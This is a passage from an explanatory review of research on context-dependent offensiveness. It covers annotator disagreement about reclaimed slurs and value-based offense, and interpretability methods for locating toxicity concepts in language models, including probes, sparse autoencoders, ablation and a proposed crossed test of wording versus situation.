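| n-word | 24.2% | 54.3% |

Each annotator answered both questions about the same post, which may have encouraged them to give different answers. That would not easily explain why the gap was about twice as large for the n-word as for the b-word, which is now common in mainstream American speech. Annotators wanted between a quarter and two-fifths of posts reported even when they imagined an author from the group.

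Annotators still disagreed when they knew the author's group. Alpha for the reporting question averaged 0.18 when the author was in the group and 0.15 when the author was outside it. For the n-word with an outside author, alpha was −0.06. The votes were split almost evenly, and the annotators agreed no better than chance about which posts to report.

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest some reasons for their disagreement. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as a word that cisgender gay men had reclaimed, and to which trans people were outsiders. If a post were labeled "the author is in the group," that person would still find the label ambiguous. Others had grown up in countries where the words carried different weight. A platform could not remove this disagreement by finding out who wrote each post, and Chance and colleagues oppose using software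 to predict authors' identities because it would support surveillance.

The sample is small and unrepresentative, as the researchers acknowledge. They recruited through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and about 61 percent of those who filled in the first survey never completed the task. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about Black, queer or female social media users in general. The finding that members disagree is more reliable, because these annotators had unusually similar professional backgrounds and a more varied group would probably disagree at least as much.

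### The same sentence and different values

People also disagree about sentences that contain no slur or insult. For *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026) wrote 2,532 neutrally worded sentences about 212 controversial topics. Each sentence, such as "(S)he consumes pornography", connects a person to a topic in one of 12 ways, including approving of it, doing it, or preventing others from doing it.

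American raters imagined overhearing someone say each sentence about a friend who shared their values. Five committed Christians, five conservatives, five liberals and five ecologically conscious people rated each sentence, and the majority in each group determined that group's label. In total, 1,339 sentences offended at least one group, but only 152 offended all four, including one saying that someone eats horse meat. Sentences about eating meat mostly offended the ecologically conscious, and sentences about casino gambling mostly offended Christians.

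Offense depended on how a sentence related the friend to its topic, as well as on the topic itself. Liberals took offense at 63 percent of the sentences in which their friend prevented others from doing something, compared with 23 percent for Christians. A sentence tended to offend when it linked the friend to something the group disliked or set the friend against something the group liked. A simple program using this rule scored 70 out of 100 on a measure that balances misses against false alarms. A single human rater scored 81, though this is slightly inflated because the rater's own vote helped decide the majority. GPT-5, the best of the language models tested, scored 68.5 when asked about the average person and 75 when told whose values to consider.

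Offense here depends on the values of the person the sentence concerns, whereas with a reclaimed slur it depends heavily on who is speaking. The text may not include either fact. Wiegand and colleagues compared the majority votes of two separate panels on 200 of the sentences and found substantial agreement within each value group. This does not show that liberals or Christians agree among themselves more than the annotators of slurs did, because a majority vote of five hides individual disagreements that alpha counts. The sentences are also artificial, although this let the researchers change one element at a time.

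### Comparing a model with the spread of judgments

Suppose three of six annotators would report a post and three would not. A test that gives the post a single label has to call half of these people wrong. A model that reacts moderately would then look indecisive, when it may have captured how people respond. It makes more sense to compare the model's signal with the share of people who object. Chance and colleagues do this for Perspective, whose scores were closer overall to the judgments that assumed an outside author. Their measure is the average distance between the two numbers:

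*average gap = mean over posts of |share of annotators who would report − model's score|*

If two of six annotators would report a post and the model's score is 0.90, the gap for that post is |0.33 − 0.90| = 0.57. This calculation treats the score as a probability. An internal signal is not on that scale, so a researcher would first have to convert it, or check only whether it ranks posts in the same order as people do.

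The comparison should also separate groups of people where possible. A sentence that offends nearly all liberals and almost no Christians can offend the same overall share of people as one that offends half of each group. If the text says whose values are at stake, a good concept should give a clearly high or low reading for the first sentence, depending on the group, and a middling one for the second. Similarly, adding the author's group to a post should change the signal, and based on these figures, the change should be larger for the n-word than for the b-word.

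Small panels limit how precise such a test can be. If exactly half of a community would report a post, six randomly chosen members will often split four to two or five to one. A model that correctly estimated the community's share at 0.50 would therefore miss the panel's share by about 0.16 on average. A panel of six can identify a model that reacts strongly to every slur, but it would probably not show which of two fairly good models is better.

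## How an internal concept of toxicity is found

Researchers have to find a model's concept of offensiveness among the thousands of numbers in its activations before they can test whether the concept depends on context. Most have looked for toxicity instead of offense, because large labeled collections of toxic text already exist. They mainly subtract one average activation from another, train a linear probe, or decompose activations into sparse features. Newer techniques, such as aligned probing and circuit tracing, build on these methods. The results of all three methods depend on which texts researchers chose as examples or how they described what they found. Those choices can make a model's concept look more tied to particular words than it is.

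### The difference between two averages

The simplest method takes in two sets of text, one toxic and one harmless. A researcher runs each text through the model, records its activation at one layer, and averages the activations within each set. The difference between the averages, scaled to a length of 1, is the direction:

*d = (toxic average − harmless average) / length of the difference*

The researcher scores a new text by multiplying each entry of its activation *x* by the matching entry of *d* and adding the results. This sum is the dot product, written *d · x*. The text counts as toxic if its score passes a threshold, such as the midpoint between the scores of the two averages.

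Suppose a model's activations had only two entries, one for rude wording and one for a hostile relation between speaker and listener. The training set contains hostile insults at (3, 1) and neutral remarks at (0, 0). Dividing their difference, (3, 1), by its length, √(3² + 1²) = √10, gives the direction d = (3, 1)/√10. Hostile insults score 10/√10 ≈ 3.16 along d and neutral remarks score 0, so the midpoint is 1.58.

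The researcher then tries two kinds of remark missing from the training set. "You idiot" between friends at the car has rude wording but no hostility, so it is at (3, 0). A cruel remark in polite words is at (0, 1).

| Remark | Activation | Score | Verdict at 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile insult | (3, 1) | 3.16 | toxic |
| Neutral remark | (0, 0) | 0 | harmless |
| Friendly insult | (3, 0) | 2.85 | toxic (wrong) |
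| Polite cruelty | (0, 1) | 0.32 | harmless (wrong) |

This imaginary model represents hostility perfectly in its second entry, but the direction gives wording three times as much weight as hostility. This happens because wording and hostility always occurred together in the training data, and wording differed more between the two sets. If the researcher added equal numbers of friendly insults, labeled harmless, and polite cruelties, labeled toxic, the toxic average would become (1.5, 1) and the harmless average (1.5, 0). The difference would be (0, 1), so wording would no longer affect the score. When researchers find that a model's toxicity direction responds mainly to swear words, the result may therefore reflect their choice of examples more than how the model represents toxicity.

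In real activations, no single entry represents wording or hostility. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that many entries contributed to a toxicity direction at layer 11 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, some with positive weights and some with negative ones. The direction also rotated substantially from layer to layer, so a direction that works at one layer may work badly at another.

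### Linear probes

A linear probe takes in the same two sets of activations and also yields a direction, but it finds the direction by training. It turns an activation x into a probability:

*P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))*

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of the activation, and b is an offset. If w · x + b is 0, the probability is 0.5; if it is 2, the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until toxic examples get high probabilities and harmless ones get low ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. The mean difference puts weight on any entry whose average differs between the two sets, even if that entry varies widely within each set. Training a probe can reduce the weight on such an unreliable entry.

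The extra flexibility would not help with the toy example. A probe trained on the raw numbers with the usual penalty finds the same direction, (3, 1)/√10. Many researchers first standardize each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts hostile insults at (1, 1), neutral remarks at (−1, −1), friendly insults at (1, −1) and polite cruelties at (−1, 1). The probe then weights wording and hostility equally, and gives both friendly insults and polite cruelties a probability of exactly 0.5. This routine scaling choice changes the friendly insult from clearly toxic to undecided because nothing in the training data shows which of the two entries matters.

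Probes score well on text like their training data. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe to detect toxicity in GPT-2 medium, a small, older OpenAI model. They used 561,808 online comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels, and gave the probe the last layer's activations averaged over all the tokens in each comment. The probe correctly classified 94 percent of the comments held out from training. That figure is hard to judge without knowing the share of toxic comments, because a program that called every comment harmless would also do well if toxic comments were rare.

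Lee and colleagues then compared the probe's direction with the list of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. The closest tokens were nearly all obscenities, which is weaker evidence for the lexical hypothesis than it seems.

Directions in the last layer tend to line up with words of some kind because the model is about to choose its next word there. Also, comparing a direction with single tokens can only return single tokens, and no token stands for a hostile relationship. Lee and colleagues did find components in earlier layers that pointed in a similar direction and promoted words such as "hypocritical," "arrogant" and "coward," which are judgments of character rather than profanity.

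In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) gave Google's Gemma-3-1B toxic comments from a public collection, asked it to respond, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply. They trained each probe on 500 replies, and layer 20 of 34 gave the best results. These probes therefore detect toxicity in what the model writes, whereas the GPT-2 probe detects it in what the model reads. A model could represent the two differently.

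The separately trained Gemma probes also pointed in quite different directions, although they mostly detected toxicity well. With 500 examples and activations of about a thousand entries, many directions will separate the toxic examples from the rest. A researcher who trains one probe finds one of these directions, and others might treat a friendly insult differently.

Better training examples help but may not be enough. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on a set in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" On prompts from other sources, the probes still flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, and their advantage over a text-only classifier generally shrank.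 A few of these apparent errors may be wrong labels, since the prompts were judged safe by the benchmark's own moderation process. Requests for dangerous help are not insults, but a probe that reacts to "kill" in a programming question has much the same fault as one that reacts to "idiot" between friends.

### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder takes in activations from a large body of ordinary text and needs no toxic or harmless labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The first half of the network computes how strongly each feature is active:

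*fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)*

The second half uses those strengths to rebuild the activation, with one direction dᵢ for each feature:

*x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

Training adjusts e, b, c and d to keep both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the active features small. Keeping the total strength small turns most features off. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

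Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. Claude wrote most of the short descriptions in Templeton and colleagues' catalog of safety-related features. Feature 27216484 is described as "Offensive, insulting or derogatory language, especially against minority groups and religions." Profanity has a separate feature, and so do slurs about sexual orientation and gender identity. This is encouraging because a model that represents profanity separately from insult could in principle represent a friendly obscenity as profane but not insulting.

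Feature 19415708, for insincere or sarcastic praise, comes closer to mock politeness. One of the texts that activate it most is "Your brain is so big that it sticks out from your ears!" The same autoencoder has another feature for obviously exaggerated praise, especially of products in advertisements, so the sarcasm feature probably detects more than extravagant compliments. But sarcastic praise on internet forums has its own stock phrases, and the feature could detect those without representing what the speaker thinks of the listener.

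A description based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, because it leaves out texts that should have activated the feature but did not. Templeton and colleagues say they had difficulty measuring such failures. They also think the model has far more features than their autoencoders found, perhaps by orders of magnitude. The absence of a banter feature from their catalog is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one, especially since they chose the entries for relevance to safety.

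Descriptions can also fail to distinguish insulting someone from talking about insults. Neuronpedia, a public catalog of sparse features, lists one in GPT-2 small with a machine-written description about language "related to offensiveness or inappropriate content." When active, it makes the model more likely to write "insult," "remarks," "slurs" or "humor." Those words suit a news report about an insult better than an insult itself. A researcher who searched the catalog for offensiveness could easily pick this feature and study discussions of offense by mistake.

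*Qwen-Scope* (2026) avoids descriptions by choosing features with labeled text. Its measure is a simple subtraction:

*Δ = share of toxic texts that activate the feature − share of clean texts that activate it*

A feature active in 80 percent of toxic texts and 5 percent of clean ones would have a Δ of 0.75. The method keeps up to ten features with the highest Δ at a layer and classifies a text as toxic if any of them is active on any token. In English, this rule achieved an F1 score above 0.90 on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. F1 balances misses against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

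If a feature is active at "You idiot," the rule counts the text as toxic even if a friendly reply follows, because later tokens can only add reasons to flag it. A friendship described beforehand could still keep the feature from activating.

*Qwen-Scope* also considers whether its features capture lexical cues or something more abstract, and calls the answer "mixed, but encouraging." Features chosen with English text worked well in many other languages, particularly in the larger model, so they are unlikely to detect only particular English words. But they could still be responding to words rather than situations, because a feature for swearing in any language would transfer just as well.

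Research on reasoning features gives some reason to suspect that toxicity features respond to particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of each feature's total activity came from just 30 tokens. Those tokens accounted for more than half of the activity in 30 to 78 percent of the top-ranked features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Features for insults may depend on a few words more or less than reasoning features do, but researchers can easily run the same check on them.

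### Where the labels come from

A direction can be only as sensitive to context as the labels used to find it. TextDetox (2024), the project behind the data that *Qwen-Scope* used, drew its English examples from Jigsaw's comments and a related dataset. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) defines toxic samples as those containing vulgar or profane strings, even if the overall message is neutral, and excludes direct insults of individuals or groups. For Ukrainian, the organizers used a list of obscene words to find toxic tweets. This definition applies to a companion set of sentences for rewriting, and the classification labels may be broader, but a good swear word detector would probably still do well on much of this data.

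In other studies, the labels come from a classifier. Wehner and Fritz labeled a reply toxic if a classifier called Detoxify gave it a score of at least 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author." A probe trained on those scores will tend to learn that friendly swearing is toxic. Wehner and Fritz also used Detoxify to measure whether their training had made the model less toxic, so their results could not reveal any mistakes the probe had inherited from Detoxify.

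*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) labels individual tokens. It has a model continue 2,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, scores each continuation with an off-the-shelf classifier, and then masks one token at a time. A token counts as toxic if masking it lowers the score enough, and only the activations at toxic tokens help define toxicity inside the model. This assumes that offense lies in particular tokens. A sarcastic "Thanks for holding the door" might contain no toxic token and so contribute nothing to that definition.

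Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective API made this problem circular across much of the field. Researchers used its scores both to label training data and to test the models trained on those labels, which rewarded models for repeating its errors. Perspective flags reclaimed slurs and African American English too often, so filtering training text with it also removes many of the examples from which a model could learn that such language is friendly, and later tests with Perspective cannot detect the loss.

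Perspective's scores have several habits that a probe could pick up:

- Its public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but its annotation scheme accepted either one.
- It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.
- Its scores do not measure how many people would object, yet researchers often turn them into yes-or-no labels at an arbitrary threshold such as 0.7.
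- Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of sentence openings, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 percent.

The last point means that two researchers could run the same method on the same sentences, months apart, and find different directions.

Hartmann and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not measure how much bias passes through the whole loop. A probe also doesn't necessarily copy every error in its labels. Training tends to average out a classifier's scattered mistakes, so the probe may be more accurate than its labels. But training cannot average out a consistent mistake, such as scoring every friendly obscenity as toxic, because nothing in the labels distinguishes that mistake from the definition of toxicity.

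### A failed search on ToxiGen

ToxiGen is a collection of 274,000 toxic and benign statements about minority groups. Most of the toxic ones are implicit, so they contain fewer swear words and slurs that a direction could be based on. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) failed to find a toxicity direction with ToxiGen in a side experiment in *From Directions to Cones*, a study of truth.

They tested candidate directions by ablation, which removes a direction from the model's activations at every layer and token:

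*x′ = x − (d · x) d*

In the toy example, ablating the direction (3, 1)/√10 moves a hostile insult from (3, 1) to (0, 0). A polite cruelty moves from (0, 1) to (−0.3, 0.9), which leaves nine-tenths of its hostility. Ablation can therefore work well on open insults but have little effect on implicit ones.

Yu and colleagues tried two directions for toxicity. The first was the mean difference between ToxiGen's toxic and benign statements. When they ablated it, the model no longer refused outright but still did not produce toxic text. The second came from comparing the activations of a model that writes toxic text with those of a model that does not, and ablating it made the output unintelligible. They concluded that they had not found a valid linear direction for toxicity.

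One explanation is that implicit toxicity has no single direction, which would make sense if recognizing it takes different knowledge for each group and stereotype. But the test measured whether the model would write toxic text, and a model might recognize a demeaning statement yet decline to write one for other reasons. The mean difference did affect how the model refused, so it captured something the model used. Yu and colleagues don't report how well either direction separated toxic statements from benign ones, which would have tested recognition more directly.

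The researchers' procedure may also partly explain the ToxiGen result. They were looking for a cone, a set of several directions that all control the same concept, and they also failed to find a meaningful one for sentiment in movie reviews, even though earlier researchers had reported a linear direction for sentiment. The ToxiGen result is a reason to doubt that a direction learned from open insults covers implicit ones, but it is weak evidence that models have no concept of implicit toxicity. A stronger study would look for both kinds of direction in the same model and start by checking how well each one sorts statements that weren't used to find it.

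## A test that separates words from situation

Rude words and hostile situations usually occur together, and a crossed test separates them. The researcher puts each of two remarks, one rude and one mild, into a hostile situation and a friendly one, which gives four versions of the same event.

Suppose a woman drops a tray of plates in the staff canteen, and a male colleague says either "You idiot" or "Bless your heart." In the hostile situation, he has spent months telling the team that hiring her was a mistake. In the friendly situation, he has shared a desk with her for ten years and is already picking up the pieces. Each remark is paired with both situations.

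| | He thinks hiring her was a mistake | He is picking up the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| "You idiot" | open insult | banter |
| "Bless your heart" | condescension | sympathy |

These descriptions are only the researcher's guesses, so people need to rate how offensive each version is. Their ratings may depend on the situation less than the researcher expects. In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) gave people simulated arguments between friends, partners and relatives, with a backstory that made one character look either better or worse. The worse backstory made that character's individual remarks seem more problematic by only 0.23 standard deviations, while ratings of the character as a communicator changed by 0.55 and sympathy for the character by 0.92. If people's ratings barely change with the situation, a model whose output doesn't change either should not be counted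 as wrong.

Shen and colleagues showed each participant only one kind of backstory. A crossed test should do the same, because a rater who sees all four canteen stories will soon guess what the researcher is looking for.

The two remarks should also serve roughly the same purpose in the conversation. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), a study of child safety in chatbots, changed "Recommend a good movie" to "Recommend an explicit movie" and treated the underlying intent as unchanged. Refusals rose, which the study attributes to the alarming word. But asking for an explicit movie is a different request, so some of those refusals may be sensible responses to its meaning. "You idiot" and "Bless your heart" are not perfectly matched either, so a test needs many pairs of remarks.

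### The word effect, the context effect and their interaction

Let RH be the average score of the rude remarks in hostile situations, RF the rude remarks in friendly ones, and MH and MF the same for the mild remarks. The word effect is the average change when rude words replace mild ones and the situation stays the same:

*word effect = [(RH − MH) + (RF − MF)] / 2*

The context effect is the average change when a hostile situation replaces a friendly one and the words stay the same:

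*context effect = [(RH − RF) + (MH − MF)] / 2*

The interaction is the difference between the context effect on rude words and the context effect on mild words:

*interaction = (RH − RF) − (MH − MF)*

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | RH | RF | MH | MF | Word effect | Context effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.675 | 0.125 | −0.05 |
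| People | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Rude words raise the probe's score by 0.65 in hostile situations and 0.70 in friendly ones, an average of 0.675. Hostility raises the probe's score by only 0.10 for rude remarks and 0.15 for mild ones, but it raises people's ratings by 0.75 and 0.65. The probe agrees closely with people about open insults and sympathy, so it would look accurate on a dataset that contained little else.

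The interaction matters when a model handles one kind of case and not the other. Suppose a model scored banter correctly but missed condescension, with scores of 0.90, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. Context would change its score by 0.70 for rude remarks but only 0.10 for polite ones. The interaction of 0.60 is the difference between these changes. The context effect of 0.40 is their average, so on its own it would wrongly suggest moderate sensitivity to context for both kinds of remark.

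These effects also depend on the scale. A probe's probabilities are squeezed together near 0 and 1, so a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 looks trivial even though the underlying sum, w · x + b, rises by about 2.3, slightly more than it does between 0.5 and 0.9. It is safer to calculate a probe's effects from that sum. The sum and the human ratings are on different scales, but the researcher can still compare ratios. The invented probe's context effect is 0.19 times its word effect on the probability scale and 0.28 times on the raw scale, both far below the people's ratio of 4.7.

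Averages can also hide errors that matter in practice. The invented probe ranks the hostile version above the friendly one for both remarks, but any threshold low enough to flag the condescension, which scores 0.25, also flags the banter, which scores 0.80. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) found this problem in real probes for harmful requests, using 70 harmful requests paired with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar phrasing. In five models, probes trained on broader data ranked the harmful request above its partner in 83 to 93 percent of pairs, but at their original thresholds they also flagged 69 to 99 percent of the harmless requests.

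When Schwarz trained new readouts on matched examples, the readouts recovered the distinction in all three models tested. A researcher should therefore run the crossed test twice, once with an ordinary toxicity direction and once with a direction trained on crossed examples. The researcher should keep all four versions of a story in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe could do well because it was trained on the same story.

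### Where the situation appears in the text

In most current language models, attention covers only earlier text, so a word's activations can't depend on what comes after it. Suppose two texts are identical up through "You idiot," and then the woman laughs in one and walks out in the other. The activations at the insult will be the same in both. A researcher who measured them there would find no effect of context, even if the model could perfectly distinguish banter from real insults.

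The method of combining tokens can therefore decide the result. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, with the insult near the start and the laugh near the end. The laugh lowers the signal by 0.50, but only at the last four tokens. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

| Reading | Measured effect of the laugh |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.50 |
| Average over all 20 tokens | 0.50 × 4/20 = 0.10 |
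| Highest score at any token | 0, if the peak is at "idiot" |

Measurements from the last token, which seems the obvious choice, can be fragile. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, used activations to judge how similar sentences were. Adding one random token to the end of each sentence made comparisons based on the last token much less accurate. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a similar weakness in a direction for detecting whether a case breaks a written rule. Given a violation and a compliant case, the direction ranked the pair correctly about 95 percent of the time, but this fell to 67 percent when the text ended with the rule instead of the case.

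No reading method is best for every concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that reading the last token worked best for detecting environmental themes in text, while taking the maximum over all tokens worked best for social and governance themes. A direction should also be read the same way in testing as in training. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token did worse when the researchers used the highest score across all tokens, because activations at other positions can have different averages and spreads.

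A reasonable design puts the situation before the remark and ends every story with the same neutral sentence, such as "It was ten past one." The final token is then always the same, but its activation can reflect everything before it. A separate set of stories can include the listener's reaction between the remark and the neutral sentence, to test whether a laugh changes the signal.

Ending the prompt with "Is this remark offensive?" may change the result, though it would be simpler. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that adding a classification instruction after the text made malicious and harmless inputs easier to separate, largely regardless of the criterion in the instruction. A test that includes the question measures what the model can work out when asked, which may differ from what it represents while reading.

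Another remedy, from Springer and colleagues, is to give the model the text twice and read the activations on the second copy. The second "You idiot" comes after the first copy's laugh, so its activation can reflect the laugh. But people rarely tell a story twice in a row, so this also tests the model under unusual conditions.

Scoring every token is also useful. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to map where a probe reacts. Such a map could show the signal rising at "idiot" and then falling at "laughing," which a single score for the whole text would hide.

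### Ruling out simpler explanations

A large context effect doesn't prove that the model has combined the remark with its situation. The signal might rise at unpleasant words such as "hates" and fall at pleasant ones such as "friend," wherever they occur. The situations should therefore imply the relationship through facts. For example, a situation could suggest closeness without the word "friend" by saying that two people have shared a desk for ten years, or that one has the other's spare key.

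Writers will still leave clues by accident, so the researcher should also train a bag-of-words classifier on the finished texts. This kind of classifier ignores word order. In its simplest form, it gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. If *r* is the total for the rude remark, *m* for the mild one, *h* for the hostile situation and *f* for the friendly one, its interaction is:

*[(r + h) − (r + f)] − [(m + h) − (m + f)] = 0*

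On the raw scale, a word counter of this kind cannot produce an interaction, but it can produce a context effect of any size. The invented human ratings have almost no interaction, so a word counter that had learned which situations sounded friendly could match them closely. The canteen test therefore needs the word counter as a baseline. On stories that neither has seen, a probe should match people's ratings clearly better than the word counter does.

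Sadhu and colleagues used a stricter design. They wrote 200 sets, each with two rules and two scenarios. Under one rule, only the first scenario was a violation, and under the other, only the second was. Neither the rule nor the scenario alone was enough to predict the answer. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, ranked violations above compliant cases exactly 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

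Something similar is possible for offense. A man might greet someone with "Good evening, Dr. Patel" or "Look what the cat dragged in." A senior colleague he has just met would probably prefer the formal greeting, while an old friend might find it cold and laugh at the cheeky one. Suppose people rate the cheeky greeting 0.60 for the colleague and 0.05 for the friend, and the formal greeting 0.05 for the colleague and 0.40 for the friend. With the colleague as the hostile situation in the formulas, the word and context effects are only 0.10 each, but the interaction is 0.90. These ratings are invented too, and it would be hard to find enough remarks whose ratings reverse this clearly.

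Simple probes may fail this stricter test. In Sadhu and colleagues' version, directions trained on other data ranked 50 to 54 percent of pairs correctly, and the best probe trained on the crossed cases reached 67 percent. A language model that had to answer in a single token also did no better than chance. When the same model could reason step by step, it reached 85 percent on a sample of 40 sets. The task was therefore solvable, which made the low scores informative. A crossed test for offense should also include a method expected to succeed, because if every method fails, the test itself may be badly written.

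Another baseline uses a randomly initialized model, which has the same design as the real one but has not been trained. Each token still has its own list of numbers, and attention still mixes in information from earlier tokens. A probe may therefore learn to detect "idiot," and perhaps some clues to the situation, even from this untrained model. Only the amount by which a probe does better on the trained model is evidence of something that model learned.

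Control tasks measure how much a probe could achieve by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the probes on those labels. A probe could learn them only by memorizing which word had which label. Their measure, which Barez and colleagues still recommend, is:

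*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

A linear probe was right 97.2 percent of the time on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was right 97.3 percent of the time on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network's accuracy was much weaker evidence about the language model because the network was so good at memorizing.

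For offense, the memorized item would be the remark. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted control tasks to a different problem, in which a probe could succeed by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from. The same approach suggests two controls for a crossed test:

- Give every version of a remark the same random label. A probe can learn these labels by recognizing the remark and ignoring the situation.
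- Keep the real labels but shuffle them among the situations of each remark. A probe that really detects how the situation changes the remark should do much better with the unshuffled labels.

For the first control, the same remarks have to appear in training and testing, with new situations in the test.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are best solved by pure memorization, because a word like "love" keeps one label throughout the task even though it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. This is an advantage for a crossed test, which needs to rule out the possibility that the probe ignores context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more serious problem. Its probing method looked unselective because it scored 74 percent on a control task, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason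 to check a result further, but not enough to reject it.

### Changing the direction

To find out whether the model also uses the direction, the researcher has to change it and see whether the model reads the same exchange differently. The simplest change adds a multiple of the direction *d* to the activation:

*x′ = x + αd*

The number α sets the strength of the push. Suppose the researcher gives the model the banter version of the canteen story and asks, "Will she want to have lunch with him tomorrow?" If *d* represents offense in context, a positive α should make "no" more likely. In the condescension version, a negative α should make "yes" more likely. The researcher also asks, "Did he use an insulting word?" If the push changes this answer but not the answer about lunch, the direction probably represents wording.

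A push can also change answers for reasons unrelated to offense. It might make the model answer "no" to everything, so some questions should be worded the opposite way, such as "Will she avoid him tomorrow?" Pushing along a random direction of the same length shows how much any push of that size would change the answers. If the model can no longer correctly answer what the woman dropped, α is too large.

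Activation patching avoids the awkward choice of α by copying activations from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on "You idiot" in a hostile situation and in a friendly one, with the situation described before the remark, and copies the activations at those two words from the hostile run into the friendly one. The words are the same in both runs, so any change in the model's answer must come from information about the situation in the copied activations. This inference holds only if the remark is at the same position in both texts, or if a check shows that position makes no difference.

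To test only the direction, the researcher can copy just the part of the activation that lies along it:

*x′ = x(friendly) + [d · x(hostile) − d · x(friendly)] d*

The score along *d* then becomes what it was in the hostile run, and everything else stays the same. If copying the whole activation changes the answer but copying only this part does not, the model uses the situation but does not store it along this direction.

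The choice of layer also matters. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* found that patching changed the safety of chatbots' answers mainly when applied to early layers, and interprets this as sensitivity to alarming words. That seems plausible, because early layers have combined a word with less of its context. If the situation changes how a model processes an insult, the change would more likely appear in the middle or later layers.

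### Material for the test

ToxiChat is probably the best-known older dataset for offense in conversation. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) described it in *Just Say No* and built it from 2,000 Reddit threads and replies written by two early language models. Five workers read each thread, judged whether each comment was offensive, and noted whether it agreed with earlier comments. Baheti and colleagues could then identify replies that were offensive only because of what they endorsed, such as "I agree" after a demeaning remark.

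This effect of context is real but narrow, since most of the offensive replies were directly offensive. The dataset was not designed for a crossed test, so it does not put the same comment into different threads or vary the relationship between the people talking.

ToxiChat's results also show that it is easy to overestimate how much a model uses context. A classifier given the whole thread had an F1 score of 0.69 for offensive comments, compared with 0.61 for one given each comment alone and 0.40 for a bag-of-words model. But the first text in each thread has nothing before it, and the whole-thread classifier's lead over the single-comment classifier was larger there (0.74 against 0.60) than on replies (0.67 against 0.61). The whole-thread classifier started from a model trained on Reddit conversations, which probably explains more of its lead than context does.

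*COBRA Frames*, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), provides a better source of mild remarks. They collected remarks that people had reported as subtle insults, such as "Wow! You're so articulate!!", and had GPT-3.5 write an offensive and a harmless context for each. Three people rated every remark in both contexts, and all three agreed on both ratings for 172 remarks. A model given only the remarks scored exactly 50 percent, because every remark appears once with each label.

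However, the contexts in this dataset contain words that give away the answer. In the wider set, workplaces made up 28 percent of the more offensive contexts but only 6 percent of the less offensive ones, where families were more common. A probe could do fairly well just by associating workplaces with offense. The dataset also has few openly rude remarks, so it covers condescension much better than banter.

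The arguments that Shen and colleagues generated with GPT-4 have a similar gap, because they asked for subtle conflict. They are still useful because people rated the same remark under two backstories. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) contains mock politeness without slurs, taken from a television screenplay and a novel. Researchers could write a second situation for each line in which the speaker means it sincerely. For banter, they would probably have to write most of the material or adapt recorded conversations.

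### Judging a remark by its replies

The crossed test relies on raters who imagine how a listener would feel. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Redefining Toxicity*, propose measuring how people actually respond. They define toxic speech as speech that causes stress by violating the norms of its setting. On this definition, a vicious message in Chinese has low toxicity if the recipient cannot read Chinese, and a joke the speaker thinks is flattering can be toxic. This definition is closer to offense than the usual engineering one.

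They estimate it from replies:

*PONOS = number of negative replies / number of all replies*

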